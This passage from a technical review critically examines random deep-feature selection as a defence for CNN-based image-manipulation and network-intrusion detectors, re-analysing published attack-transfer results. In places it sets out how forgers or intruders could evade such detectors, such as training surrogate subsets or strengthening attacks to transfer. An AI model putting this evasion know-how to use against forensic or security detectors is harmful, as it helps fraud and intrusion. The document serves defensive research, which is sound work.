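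The gain could also depend on how the attacker computes the attack. With a Gaussian kernel, normalisation changes both the attack and the detector's decisions. To separate the two effects, one would have to compute the attack on an SVM with raw features and test it on the normalised detector. Chen and colleagues did not try this, although their attacker could, since it has the training images.

### Attacks on the pixels

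The pixel attack took about two hours per image on a four-core PC, or about 50 days for the 600 test images at one setting. Chen and colleagues therefore tested random subsets against it only for equalization and the 3 × 3 median filter, mostly with raw features. The table shows their results for subsets of 20 features and the average distortion of the attacked images.

| | Equalization | Median filter, 3 × 3 |
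|---|---|---|
| Missed without attack | 1.3% | 0% |
| Missed under attack, ε = 0.5 | 36% | 29% |
| Missed under attack, ε = 0.1 | 55% | 59% |
| PSNR at ε = 0.5 | 54.5 dB | 56.8 dB |
| PSNR at ε = 0.1 | 52.0 dB | 54.2 dB |

Against the full detector, the attack succeeded every time, so the random subset stopped between 41% and 71% of successful attacks. This share depended strongly on the attack's strength. For median filtering, continuing the attack from ε = 0.5 to 0.1 doubled its success rate but raised the root-mean-square change to the pixels only from 0.37 to 0.50 grey levels, both far too faint to see. An attacker could probably go further, but Chen and colleagues did not test values below 0.1, so they did not find where the success rate levels off.

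At the same ε, the pixel attack fooled the reduced detectors much less often than the feature attack. Both attacks reach the same depth behind the full detector's boundary, but the pixel attack moves the features in a different direction. The Gaussian model could not predict whether this direction would transfer better or worse. For SPAM features it transferred worse, which helps the defender because a real forger can change only pixels.

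With normalised features, Chen and colleagues ran the pixel attack only for equalization and only at ε = 0.5, the weakest setting. The detector was again considerably more secure than with raw features, but the result does not show how secure it would be against a forger who continues past the boundary.

### Comparison with the Gaussian model

For an attack that stops at the boundary (α = 1), the model with independent features predicts a success rate of 50%, but the measured rates were clearly lower, at 36% and 29%. The simulations with correlated features also produced rates well below 50%, and SPAM features are correlated, so this part of the theory fits the experiment. The model also correctly predicted that normalised features would be more secure.

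The simulations predicted the effect of the attack's strength less accurately. In those with correlated features, raising α from 1.2 to 2 made little difference. In the pixel experiments, a moderately stronger attack raised the success rate from well below 50% to above 50%. At least part of the extra change to the images must therefore have moved them towards the reduced detectors' boundaries. Real detectors with very few features also kept more of their accuracy than those in the simulations.

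Chen and colleagues conclude that security improved more than their theory predicted. For weak attacks, this is true relative to the model for independent features, but the stronger pixel attacks succeeded more than half the time.

### Whether a forger would be deterred

Chen and colleagues write that the success rate of attacks that change pixels drops from nearly 1 to less than 0.4. At k = 20, this holds only for attacks that stop at the boundary. They would prefer a lower rate, but argue that this one may already discourage attackers who must be certain of success.

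The argument is reasonable if the attacker has to get one particular picture past an examiner, has a single attempt and would suffer badly if caught, since even the stronger attack would fail in 41 to 45% of cases. The argument is much weaker if the attacker uploads many manipulated pictures, needs only a few to pass and loses little when the detector catches the rest.

A forger can also reduce the uncertainty in advance. Chen and colleagues' attacker has the training images, and could train detectors on many random subsets and count how many a finished forgery fools. If it fools too few, the forger can strengthen the attack or choose another picture. The forger could also attack the detectors' average output. Chen and colleagues tried this by changing the features.

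The success rates are averages over 100 subsets, so the defender can't tell from them how well a particular subset works. A rate of 36% could mean that every subset stops about two thirds of the forgeries, or that about a third of the subsets stop almost none and the others stop nearly all. A forger with one picture has the same odds in both cases, but in the second, a defender who draws one subset and keeps it has roughly a one in three chance of having almost no protection. The defender can check for this before using a subset by attacking the full detector and testing the resulting forgeries on that subset.

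## Fully connected networks and SVMs on random CNN features

Barni and colleagues tested random selection on features that a CNN has learned, and presented the results in May 2020 at ICASSP, a signal processing conference. Unlike the attacker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, theirs doesn't know about the defence and targets the original network with its old head. The defender retrains the head, gives it only K of the N features, and may replace its fully connected layers with an SVM. Any of these changes can make an attack fail, so high accuracy under attack is not enough to show that random selection works.

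### Networks, heads and attacks

The detectors classify greyscale patches of 64 × 64 pixels from the RAISE photographs as edited or unedited. Barni and colleagues built separate detectors for shrinking the image to 0.8 of its size, median filtering with a 5 × 5 window, and adaptive histogram equalization.

They used two CNNs for each task. BayarNet2016, designed by Bayar and Stamm, has three convolutional layers. The filters in its first layer are forced to respond to differences between neighbouring pixels instead of to the picture's content. The network produces 1,728 features, which pass through two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each.

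BarniNet2018 has nine convolutional layers, with no such constraint, and one fully connected layer of 250 units. Barni, Costanzo and colleagues (2018) designed it in *CNN-Based Detection of Generic Contrast Adjustment with JPEG Post-processing* after shallower networks had failed to detect contrast changes, probably because these changes leave no local traces that a few layers can easily learn. The convolutional part of their network outputs a 10 × 10 grid for each of 128 filters, or 12,800 features. The random-selection experiment used a quarter as many, 3,200, so its network must have differed somewhat from the published one.

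The patch size determines N, the number of features. Nowroozi (2020), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Image Forensics in Adversarial Setting*, calls a few thousand a good compromise. Randomisation is not effective if there are too few features to choose from, and with many more, the experiment would need much more training.

The original BayarNet2016 was trained on 100,000 patches per class and the original BarniNet2018 on 500,000. Barni and colleagues then froze the convolutional layers and trained the new heads on 20,000 patches per class from the same training data. The fully connected heads have the same layers as the original heads but fewer inputs. The SVMs almost certainly used the Gaussian kernel rather than a linear one, because Barni and colleagues tuned the kernel's parameters by cross-validation and a linear kernel has none.

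Barni and colleagues tested K values of 5, 10, 30, 50, 200, 400, 600 and N, but skipped 600 for BarniNet2018 to save time. For each K they drew 50 random subsets, trained a head on each and averaged the results. They measured clean accuracy on 4,000 patches per class and accuracy under attack on 500 edited patches. The PGD, I-FGSM and L-BFGS attacks were all computed on the original network and fooled it in 98 to 100% of cases.

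### Accuracy at different values of K

The table gives the average accuracy in percent for three of the four resizing detectors.

| Network and head | Test | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 30 | K = 50 | K = 200 | K = N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayarNet2016, fully connected | No attack | 91.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| | PGD | 69.9 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| | I-FGSM | 61.6 | 55.7 | 43.4 | 35.9 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
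| | L-BFGS | 65.6 | 62.0 | 48.8 | 40.1 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| BayarNet2016, SVM | No attack | 79.6 | 87.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| | PGD | 59.0 | 60.5 | 70.9 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
| | I-FGSM | 58.0 | 58.9 | 70.1 | 75.6 | 63.9 | 31.0 |
| | L-BFGS | 58.7 | 59.9 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 39.4 |
| BarniNet2018, fully connected | No attack | 74.4 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 100 |
| | PGD | 67.7 | 71.9 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
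| | I-FGSM | 58.7 | 59.9 | 65.5 | 66.8 | 69.6 | 75.2 |
| | L-BFGS | 60.7 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 77.9 | 81.2 |

The fully connected head on BayarNet2016 is one of the best cases for the defence. I-FGSM almost always fools the head trained on all features. With 30 random features, the head still correctly classifies 43.4% of the attacked patches, and its clean accuracy is only one point lower. Reducing the number of features to 5 helps further against all three attacks but lowers clean accuracy by seven points.

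The SVM on the same features is most robust at K = 50. Its accuracy under I-FGSM rises from 31.0% with all features to 75.6%, while its accuracy without an attack falls by 0.8 points. Below 50 features, it becomes worse at recognising edited patches of any kind, attacked or not. Chen and colleagues' simulations with correlated features had a similar optimum.

On BarniNet2018, dropping features weakens the detector. The fully connected head already withstands most of the attacks when it uses all features. Keeping only 30 features lowers clean accuracy by 7 points and accuracy under attack by 8 to 11 points.

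How many features a detector needs depends on the task and the network. For median filtering, five of BarniNet2018's 3,200 features give a clean accuracy of 97.2%, compared with 99.7% for the full set. Five features probably work this well because the flatten layer contains each filter's response at many positions. Median filtering affects the whole patch, so many of these positions hold much the same evidence. Resizing is harder to detect from a few of BarniNet2018's features, and the head needs about 200 to reach 99.7%. BayarNet2016's features are not very good for equalization even when all are used. The fully connected head's accuracy is 80.5% with all of them and 80.1% with 30.

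Barni and colleagues report that using 30 features lowers the clean accuracy of the SVMs on BayarNet2016 by 2.2%. In their results, however, accuracy falls by 2.3 points for resizing and 3.5 points for median filtering, and rises by 1.0 point for equalization. The results do include a loss of 2.2 points, but it is for the fully connected head on median filtering.

### Retraining, replacing or shrinking the head

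The results at K = N make it possible to estimate the effect of each change to the head. A fully connected head with all N features differs from the original only in being retrained. An SVM with all N features is also a different type of classifier, and only the heads with smaller K lack features. The next table, calculated from Barni and colleagues' results, gives each detector's accuracy averaged over the three attacks. The original networks classify at most 2% of the attacked patches correctly.

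| Network and task | Fully connected, all features | SVM, all features | Fully connected, 30 features | SVM, 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayarNet2016, resizing | 17% | 43% | 50% | 70% |
| BayarNet2016, median filtering | 42% | 12% | 56% | 44% |
| BayarNet2016, equalization | 74% | 75% | 82% | 84% |
| BarniNet2018, resizing | 82% | 80% | 73% | 78% |
| BarniNet2018, median filtering | 57% | 56% | 66% | 63% |
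| BarniNet2018, equalization | 31% | 43% | 58% | 68% |
| Average | 51% | 51% | 64% | 68% |

Retraining has by far the largest effect, raising the average from almost zero to 51%. Keeping only 30 features adds another 13 points for the fully connected heads and 17 for the SVMs.

Replacing the fully connected head with an SVM makes no difference on average. Barni and colleagues expected this change to make more attacks fail, since it adds a mismatch in architecture. With all features, the SVM is more accurate than the fully connected head in nine of the 18 combinations of network, task and attack, less accurate in eight and equal in one. It is much worse for median filtering on BayarNet2016, where under L-BFGS it recognises 5.0% of the patches and the fully connected head recognises 39.7%.

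The benefit of dropping features depends on how well the attack worked against the head with all features. The two types of head together give 36 combinations. In 23 of them, the head with all features recognised fewer than 75% of the attacked patches, and using 30 features improved accuracy in every case. In the other 13, it lowered accuracy in 12. Dropping features therefore moves accuracy towards a middle range, up if the attack was succeeding and down if it was failing. This resembles the Gaussian model with independent features, where the success rate of an attack approaches 50% as k becomes small.

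The defence still has some value when an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Of the 12 detectors in the table, 11 are more accurate with 30 features than with all features against whichever of the three attacks is most successful. The exception is the fully connected head for resizing on BarniNet2018. But accuracy can still be low, as with median filtering, where the heads with 30 features are 19 to 31% accurate against the most successful attack.

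The baseline at K = N is less certain than the other results. There is only one way to choose all N features, so the result cannot be averaged over different subsets, and accuracy sometimes changes sharply at K = N. For resizing on BayarNet2016, the fully connected head's accuracy under L-BFGS rises from 7.1% at K = 600 to 20.3% at K = N. For equalization on BarniNet2018, its accuracy under I-FGSM drops from 83.6% at K = 400 to 34.0% at K = N, while the SVM with the same features reaches 94.6%. The 34.0% could come from an unusual training run or a misprint. The 76.3% at K = 30 is a large gain over this baseline but a loss compared with K = 400.

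A cleaner test of random selection would attack the retrained head that uses all N features, then try the resulting patches on heads that use fewer. Chen and colleagues did the equivalent with handcrafted features. Barni and colleagues attacked the original network, and those attacks already fail against that head about half the time. This leaves fewer successful attacks for random selection to stop, so the results give only an indirect estimate of its effect.

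### Why retraining can be enough

The old and new heads receive the same feature vector from the frozen network, and a minimal attack moves that vector just past the old head's boundary. Training the new head on a smaller sample, from a new random start and with a different learning rate, shifts the boundary slightly everywhere, which can make the attack fail.

Some retrained heads also differ from the originals by more than small random shifts. The original BayarNet2016 detected resizing with 91.3% accuracy, and the retrained head with all features reached 98.0%, although it was trained on only a fifth of the training patches. For equalization, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 80.5%. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, because Barni and colleagues took the test patches for the new heads from the original test set. They do not explain the differences. However, a large change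 in the head does not guarantee protection, since I-FGSM still fooled the retrained resizing head on 99.4% of patches.

Barni and colleagues see the failures as confirmation that adversarial examples against forensic networks generally do not transfer, a finding from Barni, Kallas and colleagues' *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (2018). In that study, they used the same two architectures with larger patches and trained BayarNet2016 on two photo collections, RAISE and VISION, which contains photos from smartphones and tablets. They then attacked one network and tested the adversarial examples on another.

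The outcome depended heavily on the attack's strength. The table shows how often I-FGSM, with a minimum step size of 0.001 or 0.01 of the pixel range, fooled the second network. The figures are from Nowroozi's thesis, which reports these experiments in more detail.

| Attacked network → tested network | Task | Step 0.001 | Step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayarNet2016, RAISE → VISION | Resizing | 4.9% | 69.2% |
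| BayarNet2016, VISION → RAISE | Resizing | 0% | 0.2% |
| BayarNet2016, RAISE → VISION | Median filtering | 4.5% | 84.5% |
| BayarNet2016, VISION → RAISE | Median filtering | 7.7% | 94.1% |
| BayarNet2016 → BarniNet2018, RAISE | Resizing | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| BayarNet2016 → BarniNet2018, RAISE | Median filtering | 18.1% | 82.5% |

The attacks rarely transfer with the small step, but four of the six transfer most of the time with the large step. The stronger attack changes each pixel by about 2.5 grey levels, which causes visible artefacts in smooth areas, so a careful forger might avoid it. Still, the results do not support a general rule that forensic networks resist transferred attacks. Transfer can also depend on direction. For resizing, attacks made on the RAISE network often fool the VISION network, while the reverse almost never happens. Nowroozi suggests that attacks made on a network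 with a more intricate decision boundary may work only on that network.

Results on other detectors give less reason to rely on attacks failing to transfer. *Fragile Reconstruction*, a study of detectors for images generated by diffusion models, concludes that these detectors are highly vulnerable to attacks made on other detectors, even when the attacker knows neither the training data nor the detection method. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests retraining as a defence. Training the same model with a new random seed made attacks transfer less often, but they remained effective, and an attacker who trained several models of their own succeeded almost as often as one who attacked the target model directly.

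Replacing a neural network with an SVM is not a dependable defence either. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) tested linear and kernel SVMs, among other classifiers, on adversarial examples made for a CNN. The classifiers used handcrafted features describing edge directions, and the paper concludes that such features provide no defence against transferred attacks. The task was recognising objects in small colour photographs, so the result may not apply to forensic traces, but it agrees with the small average effect of the SVM in Barni and colleagues' experiment.

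### False alarms and robustness

Barni and colleagues attacked only edited patches, since a forger wants an edited image to pass as untouched. Accuracy under attack is therefore the share of edited patches that the head still labels as edited, while clean accuracy averages over edited and untouched patches. A head that labelled everything as edited would have 50% clean accuracy and 100% accuracy under attack.

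This bias can explain a strange result for equalization on BayarNet2016. With all features, the fully connected head has a clean accuracy of 80.5%, but under I-FGSM it gets 93.9% right. Let t be the share of edited patches that the head recognises without an attack and f the share of untouched patches that it wrongly flags. With equally many patches of each kind, clean accuracy is

A = (t + 1 − f) / 2, so f = t + 1 − 2A.

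If the 500 attacked patches are typical and the attack makes none of them easier to recognise, t is at least 0.939. With A = 0.805, f is at least 0.33, so the head flags about a third or more of all untouched patches. For the head with five features, the same calculation gives at least 43%.

Either assumption could be wrong. In the earlier transfer experiments, Nowroozi attacked only patches that the original network had classified correctly, and if Barni and colleagues did the same here, the attacked patches were easier to classify than average. The attack might also make equalized patches easier to recognise, because equalization amplifies faint noise and an attack that moves every pixel up or down by the same amount adds more of it. Separate error rates for untouched and edited patches would show whether the assumptions hold, but the paper reports neither.

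False alarms cannot explain all of the improvement from dropping features, even in this task. Under L-BFGS, accuracy rises from 35.1% with all features to 88.0% with five, while the lower bound on false alarms rises only from 33% to 43%. In the favourable resizing case, the bias must be small, because the head with 30 features has a clean accuracy of 97.0% and so can flag at most 6% of the untouched patches.

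A small bias may still matter there, because minimal attacks leave patches close to the boundary. Shifting the boundary slightly towards the untouched class could catch many attacked patches while raising few false alarms. A defender could do this deliberately by lowering the score above which the original head classifies a patch as edited. A fair comparison would set every head to the same false alarm rate before attacking it.

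The small number of false alarms also suggests that the defence could work better on whole photographs than on single patches. An edited photograph in these experiments contains more than a thousand patches. When Barni, Costanzo and colleagues introduced BarniNet2018 earlier, they averaged the network's scores over all patches of an image. On uncompressed images, this raised accuracy from 93.5% on single patches to almost perfect detection on whole images.

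In the favourable resizing case, the head with 30 features flags 43.4% of patches attacked with I-FGSM and at most 6% of untouched ones, so an examiner could often detect an attacked photograph by counting the flagged patches. With all features, the head flags only 0.6% of attacked patches, so counting would not help. This assumes that the average holds for the particular photograph and the defender's subset. Barni and colleagues tested only single patches and report no spread across the 50 subsets, so some subsets could flag hardly any attacked patches.

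The number of attacked patches also limits the precision of comparisons. If a single head recognises half of 500 patches, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. Averaging over many heads reduces variation from the choice of feature subset, but not from the choice of patches. Comparisons between heads are more precise if the heads are tested on the same patches, but differences of two or three points still mean little.

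### Attacks that stop early

All three attacks aim for a small change to the image. Barni and colleagues used Foolbox, a library of attacks, mostly with its standard settings. According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, even PGD stops each run by default when it finds an adversarial example, and a search adapts the step size and the limit on the change.

This helps explain why PGD, usually considered a strong attack, does so badly here. For median filtering on BayarNet2016, the retrained head with all features recognises 81.9% of patches under PGD but only 4.3% under I-FGSM. Barni and colleagues searched I-FGSM's step sizes in increments of 0.001 of the pixel range, about a quarter of a grey level. I-FGSM therefore tends to overshoot the boundary, while PGD can reduce its step until it barely crosses it.

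Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, measured the difference on similar detectors and found that attacks which continue past the boundary transfer in most cases. For median filtering on BayarNet2016, their basic PGD attack had an average PSNR of 74.5 dB, a root-mean-square change of about 0.05 grey levels, while I-FGSM averaged 59.7 dB, or about 0.26 grey levels.

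For equalization, PGD with the usual settings failed to find adversarial examples for most patches, so Barni and colleagues changed the settings. They used a step size of 0.025 and a limit of 0.01, both as fractions of the pixel range, and turned off the search for a smaller change. Because the step is larger than the limit, a single step moves nearly every pixel to the limit, about 2.5 grey levels from its original value. The PGD attack on equalization was therefore much coarser than on the other two tasks, so comparing the results gives little evidence of which task is harder to attack.

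Saving an image can also undo very small changes, because ordinary image files store grey levels as whole numbers. If an attack moves every pixel by a quarter of a level, for example, the change is lost. In Nowroozi's transfer experiments, I-FGSM with the small step fooled BarniNet2018 on 18.1% of median-filtered patches before the pixels were rounded and on 0.4% afterwards. With the large step, the rate rose from 82.5% to 87.7% after rounding.

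Barni and colleagues report no such test for random selection, although their attacks are often just as faint. A forger who has to save the image as an ordinary file would need larger changes than many of those in the experiment. Larger changes usually transfer better, so the classifiers would probably be less accurate against this forger than in the published results under attack.

### An attacker who knows about the selection

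Barni and colleagues left two main questions about attackers open: how well the defence works against stronger attacks, and what happens when the attacker knows the type of head and that the defender selects features at random, but doesn't know the key. Such an attacker could use EOT instead of attacking the original network. Nowroozi also asks how much an attacker who can query the detector would learn about the key, and suggests trying other fully connected layers and other SVM kernels.

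*A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) still lists attackers who know about the random selection as a subject for future research. *Random Deep Feature Selection's Efficiency in Securing Image Manipulation Detectors* (2024) describes an experiment with the same number of tasks, networks and attacks. It also concludes that random selection hinders transfer, although retraining or changing the detector can be enough to do so.

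In the original experiment, the defence relies on the attacker not knowing that the head has changed. This is hard to keep secret once a defence is well known, and Barni and colleagues have published both their method and code.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studied transferred attacks on a large scale, using the image datasets CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Attackers could do better by preparing their attacks on a defended model when the target was defended and on an undefended one when it was not. Revealing that a defence existed, even without details of the model or the method, could therefore make the target less secure.

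## The same defence applied to network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detector labels records of network connections as normal or malicious, and an attacker tries to make malicious traffic pass as normal. In *Resisting Deep Learning Models Against Adversarial Attack Transferability via Feature Randomization* (2022), Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues applied random deep feature selection to this task. They report that the defence detects more than 60% of attacked samples, even when the attacker knows which features the defender kept. Their tests do not support the claim about attackers who know the features, because none of the attacks they ran used that knowledge.

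Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) published the study under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Services Computing*. The journal version has the same headline figure and adds tests on VIPPrint, a dataset of printed and scanned pictures.

### Connection records as pictures

The traffic comes from UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of about 2.5 million connection records that mixes ordinary activity with simulated attacks such as worms, backdoors and denial of service. Nowroozi and colleagues removed six of the 48 features in each record, including the addresses and port numbers, and arranged the other 42 in a 6 × 7 grid. They then turned the grid into a 64 × 64 image because their CNNs could not use such small inputs.

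They do not explain how 42 numbers fill 4,096 pixels. If they enlarged the grid as one would a photograph, each number covers about 98 pixels. Either way, the image contains no more information than the 42 numbers do, and which numbers are neighbours depends only on the order in which the features were listed. A CNN's filters detect local patterns, which come from the scene or the editing in a photograph but largely from the feature order here.

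The two CNNs have the architectures that Barni and colleagues used for photographs, and N is again 1,728 for the shallow network and 3,200 for the deep one. After training on about 447,000 images, half of them malicious, the shallow network classified 95.86% of the test images correctly and the deep one 96.42%.

For the defence, Nowroozi and colleagues froze each CNN and trained Gaussian-kernel SVMs on random subsets of K features from its flatten layer, using 120,000 samples. They drew 50 subsets for each K from 5 to 400 and trained one SVM on each subset.

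Without an attack, dropping features lowers accuracy only slightly. The shallow network's SVMs are 95.14% accurate with five features and 96.01% with all of them, and the deep network's are 93.75% and 96.18% accurate. When Barni and colleagues detected resized photographs with an SVM on the shallow architecture, using only five features lowered accuracy by 15 points. The difference is probably due to redundancy, since all 1,728 features are functions of the same 42 numbers and many of them must overlap heavily.

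### Eight attacks on the CNN

Nowroozi and colleagues ran eight attacks on 500 malicious test samples per network. Five were FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, L-BFGS and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), and they ran C&W at two strengths. The sixth, the basic iterative method (BIM), is usually another name for I-FGSM. They cite the same source for both but list them as separate attacks with different settings. The seventh, the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), calculates how each pixel affects the score of each class and changes the few pixels with the most useful effect. The eighth, DeepFool, treats the network as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the label changes.

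Most of the attacks fooled the CNNs at least 96% of the time. The exceptions were DeepFool (38% on the shallow network and 58% on the deep one), JSMA on the shallow network (72%) and FGSM on the deep one (69%).

The table shows the percentage of attacked samples that the SVMs still labelled as malicious for five of the attacks. Each SVM received the features it was trained on.

| Network | Test | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 30 | K = 50 | K = 200 | K = 400 | K = N |
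|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | I-FGSM | 66.1 | 58.0 | 73.3 | 71.6 | 60.1 | 69.1 | under 1 |
| | PGD | 45.4 | 53.3 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 63.7 | 70.7 | under 1 |
| | L-BFGS | 77.5 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 69.9 | under 1 |
| | DeepFool | 69.7 | 56.9 | 67.6 | 71.9 | 59.8 | 68.6 | under 1 |
| | C&W, weaker | 76.8 | 57.9 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 69.7 | under 1 |
| Deep | I-FGSM | 15.5 | 23.0 | 40.9 | 38.5 | 63.4 | 53.4 | under 1 |
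| | PGD | 23.7 | 34.8 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 67.5 | 57.8 | under 1 |
| | L-BFGS | 34.7 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 46.9 | 65.0 | 33.2 | under 1 |
| | DeepFool | 43.0 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 48.8 | under 1 |
| | C&W, weaker | 80.3 | 85.0 | 77.3 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 48.0 | under 1 |

With 30 features, the shallow network's SVMs detect 64 to 74% of the samples, depending on the attack, compared with almost none when they use all the features.

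The share of adversarial samples that the deep network's SVMs catch depends much more on the attack. With ten features, they catch 85% of the C&W samples but only 23% of the I-FGSM samples. I-FGSM changed the images far more, by an average of 2.6 grey levels per pixel compared with 0.05 for C&W, so its greater success fits the earlier finding that stronger attacks transfer better. K = 200 is the only size at which the SVMs catch more than 60% of the samples from every attack. At K = 400, they catch between 33% and 58%.

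Some of the published figures cannot be right. For the shallow network, FGSM changed the average pixel by 80 grey levels and I-FGSM by 3, yet the SVMs' results for the two attacks are almost identical at every K. The SVMs probably received the same attacked samples twice. For BIM on the deep network, accuracy is 33% with 10 features, 80% with 30 and 50% with 50. The 80% looks like a misprint.

### One SVM as the baseline

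Taken at face value, the results for the shallow network are the best evidence so far for random selection. In the forensic experiments, replacing the head with an SVM stopped about half of the attacks, and using only 30 randomly selected features stopped another 17% on average. With the shallow network, replacing the head stops almost no attacks, so almost all of the gain comes from random selection.

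The study's data record, *Defeating Adversarial Attacks Againt Adversarial attacks in Network Security* (2022), gives the same conclusion as the forensic study, that changing or retraining the detector is sometimes enough to prevent transfer. Nowroozi and colleagues repeat this in their paper, although their results for SVMs with all features contradict it.

The baseline is also doubtful because it rests on a single SVM for each network. Training one with all 1,728 features took over six hours, so training 50 would have taken about two weeks. For the shallow network, most of the change happens between 1,728 and 400 features. With 400, its SVMs already catch about 70% of the samples, roughly as many as with 30.

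The DeepFool results are especially odd. The attack failed on 62% of these samples, which the shallow CNN still classified as malicious. An SVM that uses all of the CNN's features and is 96% accurate on ordinary traffic should detect most of them too, but it detected fewer than 1%. This would make sense if Nowroozi and colleagues had tested the SVM only on samples that fooled the CNN, but they write that they used 500 samples for each attack.

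The Gaussian kernel may explain this. An SVM with this kernel gives the same default label to all inputs that are far from every support vector. If the attacks push feature vectors that far away, a single SVM will catch either nearly all of the attacked samples or nearly none. An average over 50 SVMs would then depend mainly on how many of them happen to have "malicious" as their default label. This would also explain why the type of attack hardly matters for the shallow network at K = 400. The SVMs there catch between 68.6% and 70.7% of the attacked samples for every attack, even though some attacks changed the images more than 30 times as much as others.

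This is only a hypothesis, and it fits the deep network less well because the attack matters more there. We could test it with the individual results of the 50 SVMs, but Nowroozi and colleagues report only averages. If it is correct, a defender who draws one subset has a 30% chance of getting a detector that misses nearly every attacked sample.

### Two tests of what the attacker knows

Nowroozi and colleagues ran two versions of their test. The "match" version, which produced the figures above, is supposed to represent an attacker who knows which features the defender selected, and the "mis-match" version is supposed to represent one who knows only how many.

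The mis-match test paired each of the 50 SVMs for a given K with the attacked samples' features from all 50 subsets in turn. Only 50 of the 2,500 combinations pair an SVM with the subset it was trained on. In the other 98%, the SVM receives numbers from the wrong positions, so its output is meaningless, as if a formula that expects a patient's temperature and pulse were given height and weight.

No deployed system would work like the mis-match test, because the defender knows the key and always gives the SVM the right features. An attacker who doesn't know the feature positions is less able to design an effective sample, but the defender still reads the same features from it. The test therefore doesn't correspond to any attacker. Nowroozi and colleagues don't report repeating it with unattacked traffic, which would show how much of the result is due to the attack.

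They conclude that the detector is more robust in the mis-match test than in the match test. In their results for the deep network with 5 to 50 features, the opposite is true for every attack. With ten features and the weaker C&W attack, for example, the SVMs catch 37% of the samples in the mis-match test and 85% in the match test. If the tests measured what they are supposed to, an attacker who learned the secret positions would become much less successful.

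The match test is a valid experiment, but its attacker differs from the one Nowroozi and colleagues describe. They used the same attacked samples in both tests and made them against the original CNN, before any selection, so the attack does not depend on the positions. The match test therefore measures how often an attack on the original network transfers to a new head, which is what Barni and colleagues measured.

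The attacked samples are the same for K = N as for K = 400, so the difference in results must come from the SVMs. The paper instead attributes the detector's insecurity at K = N to the attacker knowing all the positions, which is the same confusion as before.

An attacker who knew the positions of the selected features could train a similar SVM on them and attack it together with the frozen network. The study does not test such an attack, so its results don't show how well the SVMs would withstand one.

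### The 60% threshold

Nowroozi and colleagues assume that a model is secure if it detects more than 60% of attacked samples. They give no reason for this threshold, and it is low for an intrusion detector, because an intruder can often try again with a different variant. If each attempt has a 40% chance of evading detection and the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 78% of the time in three attempts and 92% of the time in five. Attempts against the same SVM are probably not independent, so these figures could be lower, but a 60% detection rate would still give little protection against a persistent intruder.

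The results are also too imprecise for such a threshold. If each SVM catches nearly all or nearly none of the samples, the average over 50 SVMs has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a measured 62% could easily correspond to a true average of 50% or 70%.

For the shallow network, K = 30 passes the threshold for every attack, K = 50 fails for two of them, K = 200 fails narrowly for DeepFool, and K = 400 passes for all. Nowroozi and colleagues recommend 200 to 400 features for this network, overlooking the DeepFool result. For the deep network, only K = 200 passes, so no size in the study passes for both networks. The results show no clear trend that would help a defender choose K for a new network.

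### An unequal comparison with fine-tuning

Nowroozi and colleagues also tested a rival defence, which continues the CNN's training on attacked samples so that it learns to recognise them. For each attack, they fine-tuned a copy of each network and tested it on samples from the other attacks. The deep network's copies detected at least 95% of the samples in every combination. The shallow network's copies detected at least 97%, except in some combinations involving PGD, where they detected almost none.

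They then attacked the fine-tuned networks directly and fooled them completely. They conclude from this that fine-tuning is ineffective and random selection is the better defence.

Nowroozi and colleagues never attacked the SVMs directly. Against samples made to fool the original CNN, fine-tuning mostly did much better than random selection, but it failed a harder test that they did not run on random selection. They also do not report false alarms for the fine-tuned networks, so part of fine-tuning's success could come from labelling more traffic as malicious in general. Even so, these networks clearly show that attacks can fail to transfer to a network that is not robust.

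### From pixels back to packets

The detector creates the image from its records of the traffic, so an intruder cannot control the pixels directly, as a forger can. The intruder has to change the traffic instead, so that the detector computes the desired image.

Nearly all of the attacked images probably could not come from any connection record. The detector builds each image from 42 numbers, but the attacks can change 4,096 pixels separately. If each number fills a block of equal pixels, for example, an attack that changes the pixels in a block by different amounts produces an image the detector would never create. Nowroozi and colleagues do not convert their attacked images back into connection records or check whether such records could exist.

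Many changes to the 42 numbers are impossible as well. The records include byte counts, packet counts and average packet sizes, which have to agree with one another. Other values depend on how the victim's computer responds. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists only 25 of 82 features in one traffic dataset, and 27 of 83 in another, as under the attacker's control. The altered traffic also still has to carry out the attack.

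These limits make it harder to fool the original CNN, but they do not necessarily make random selection a better defence. An intruder who cannot adjust single pixels might slow down an attack or pad its packets until the whole record resembles normal traffic. In the Gaussian model, a change of this kind, which moved the features towards the other class, transferred to every subset. The pixel attacks mostly exploit details of one network's decision boundary, so they may transfer less often than realistic attacks would. Attackers can also deliberately make their attacks transfer better. *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks* (2023) reports such improvements for FGSM, JSMA, L-BFGS and other attacks on two traffic datasets.

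### Poisoned training data and "perfect" knowledge

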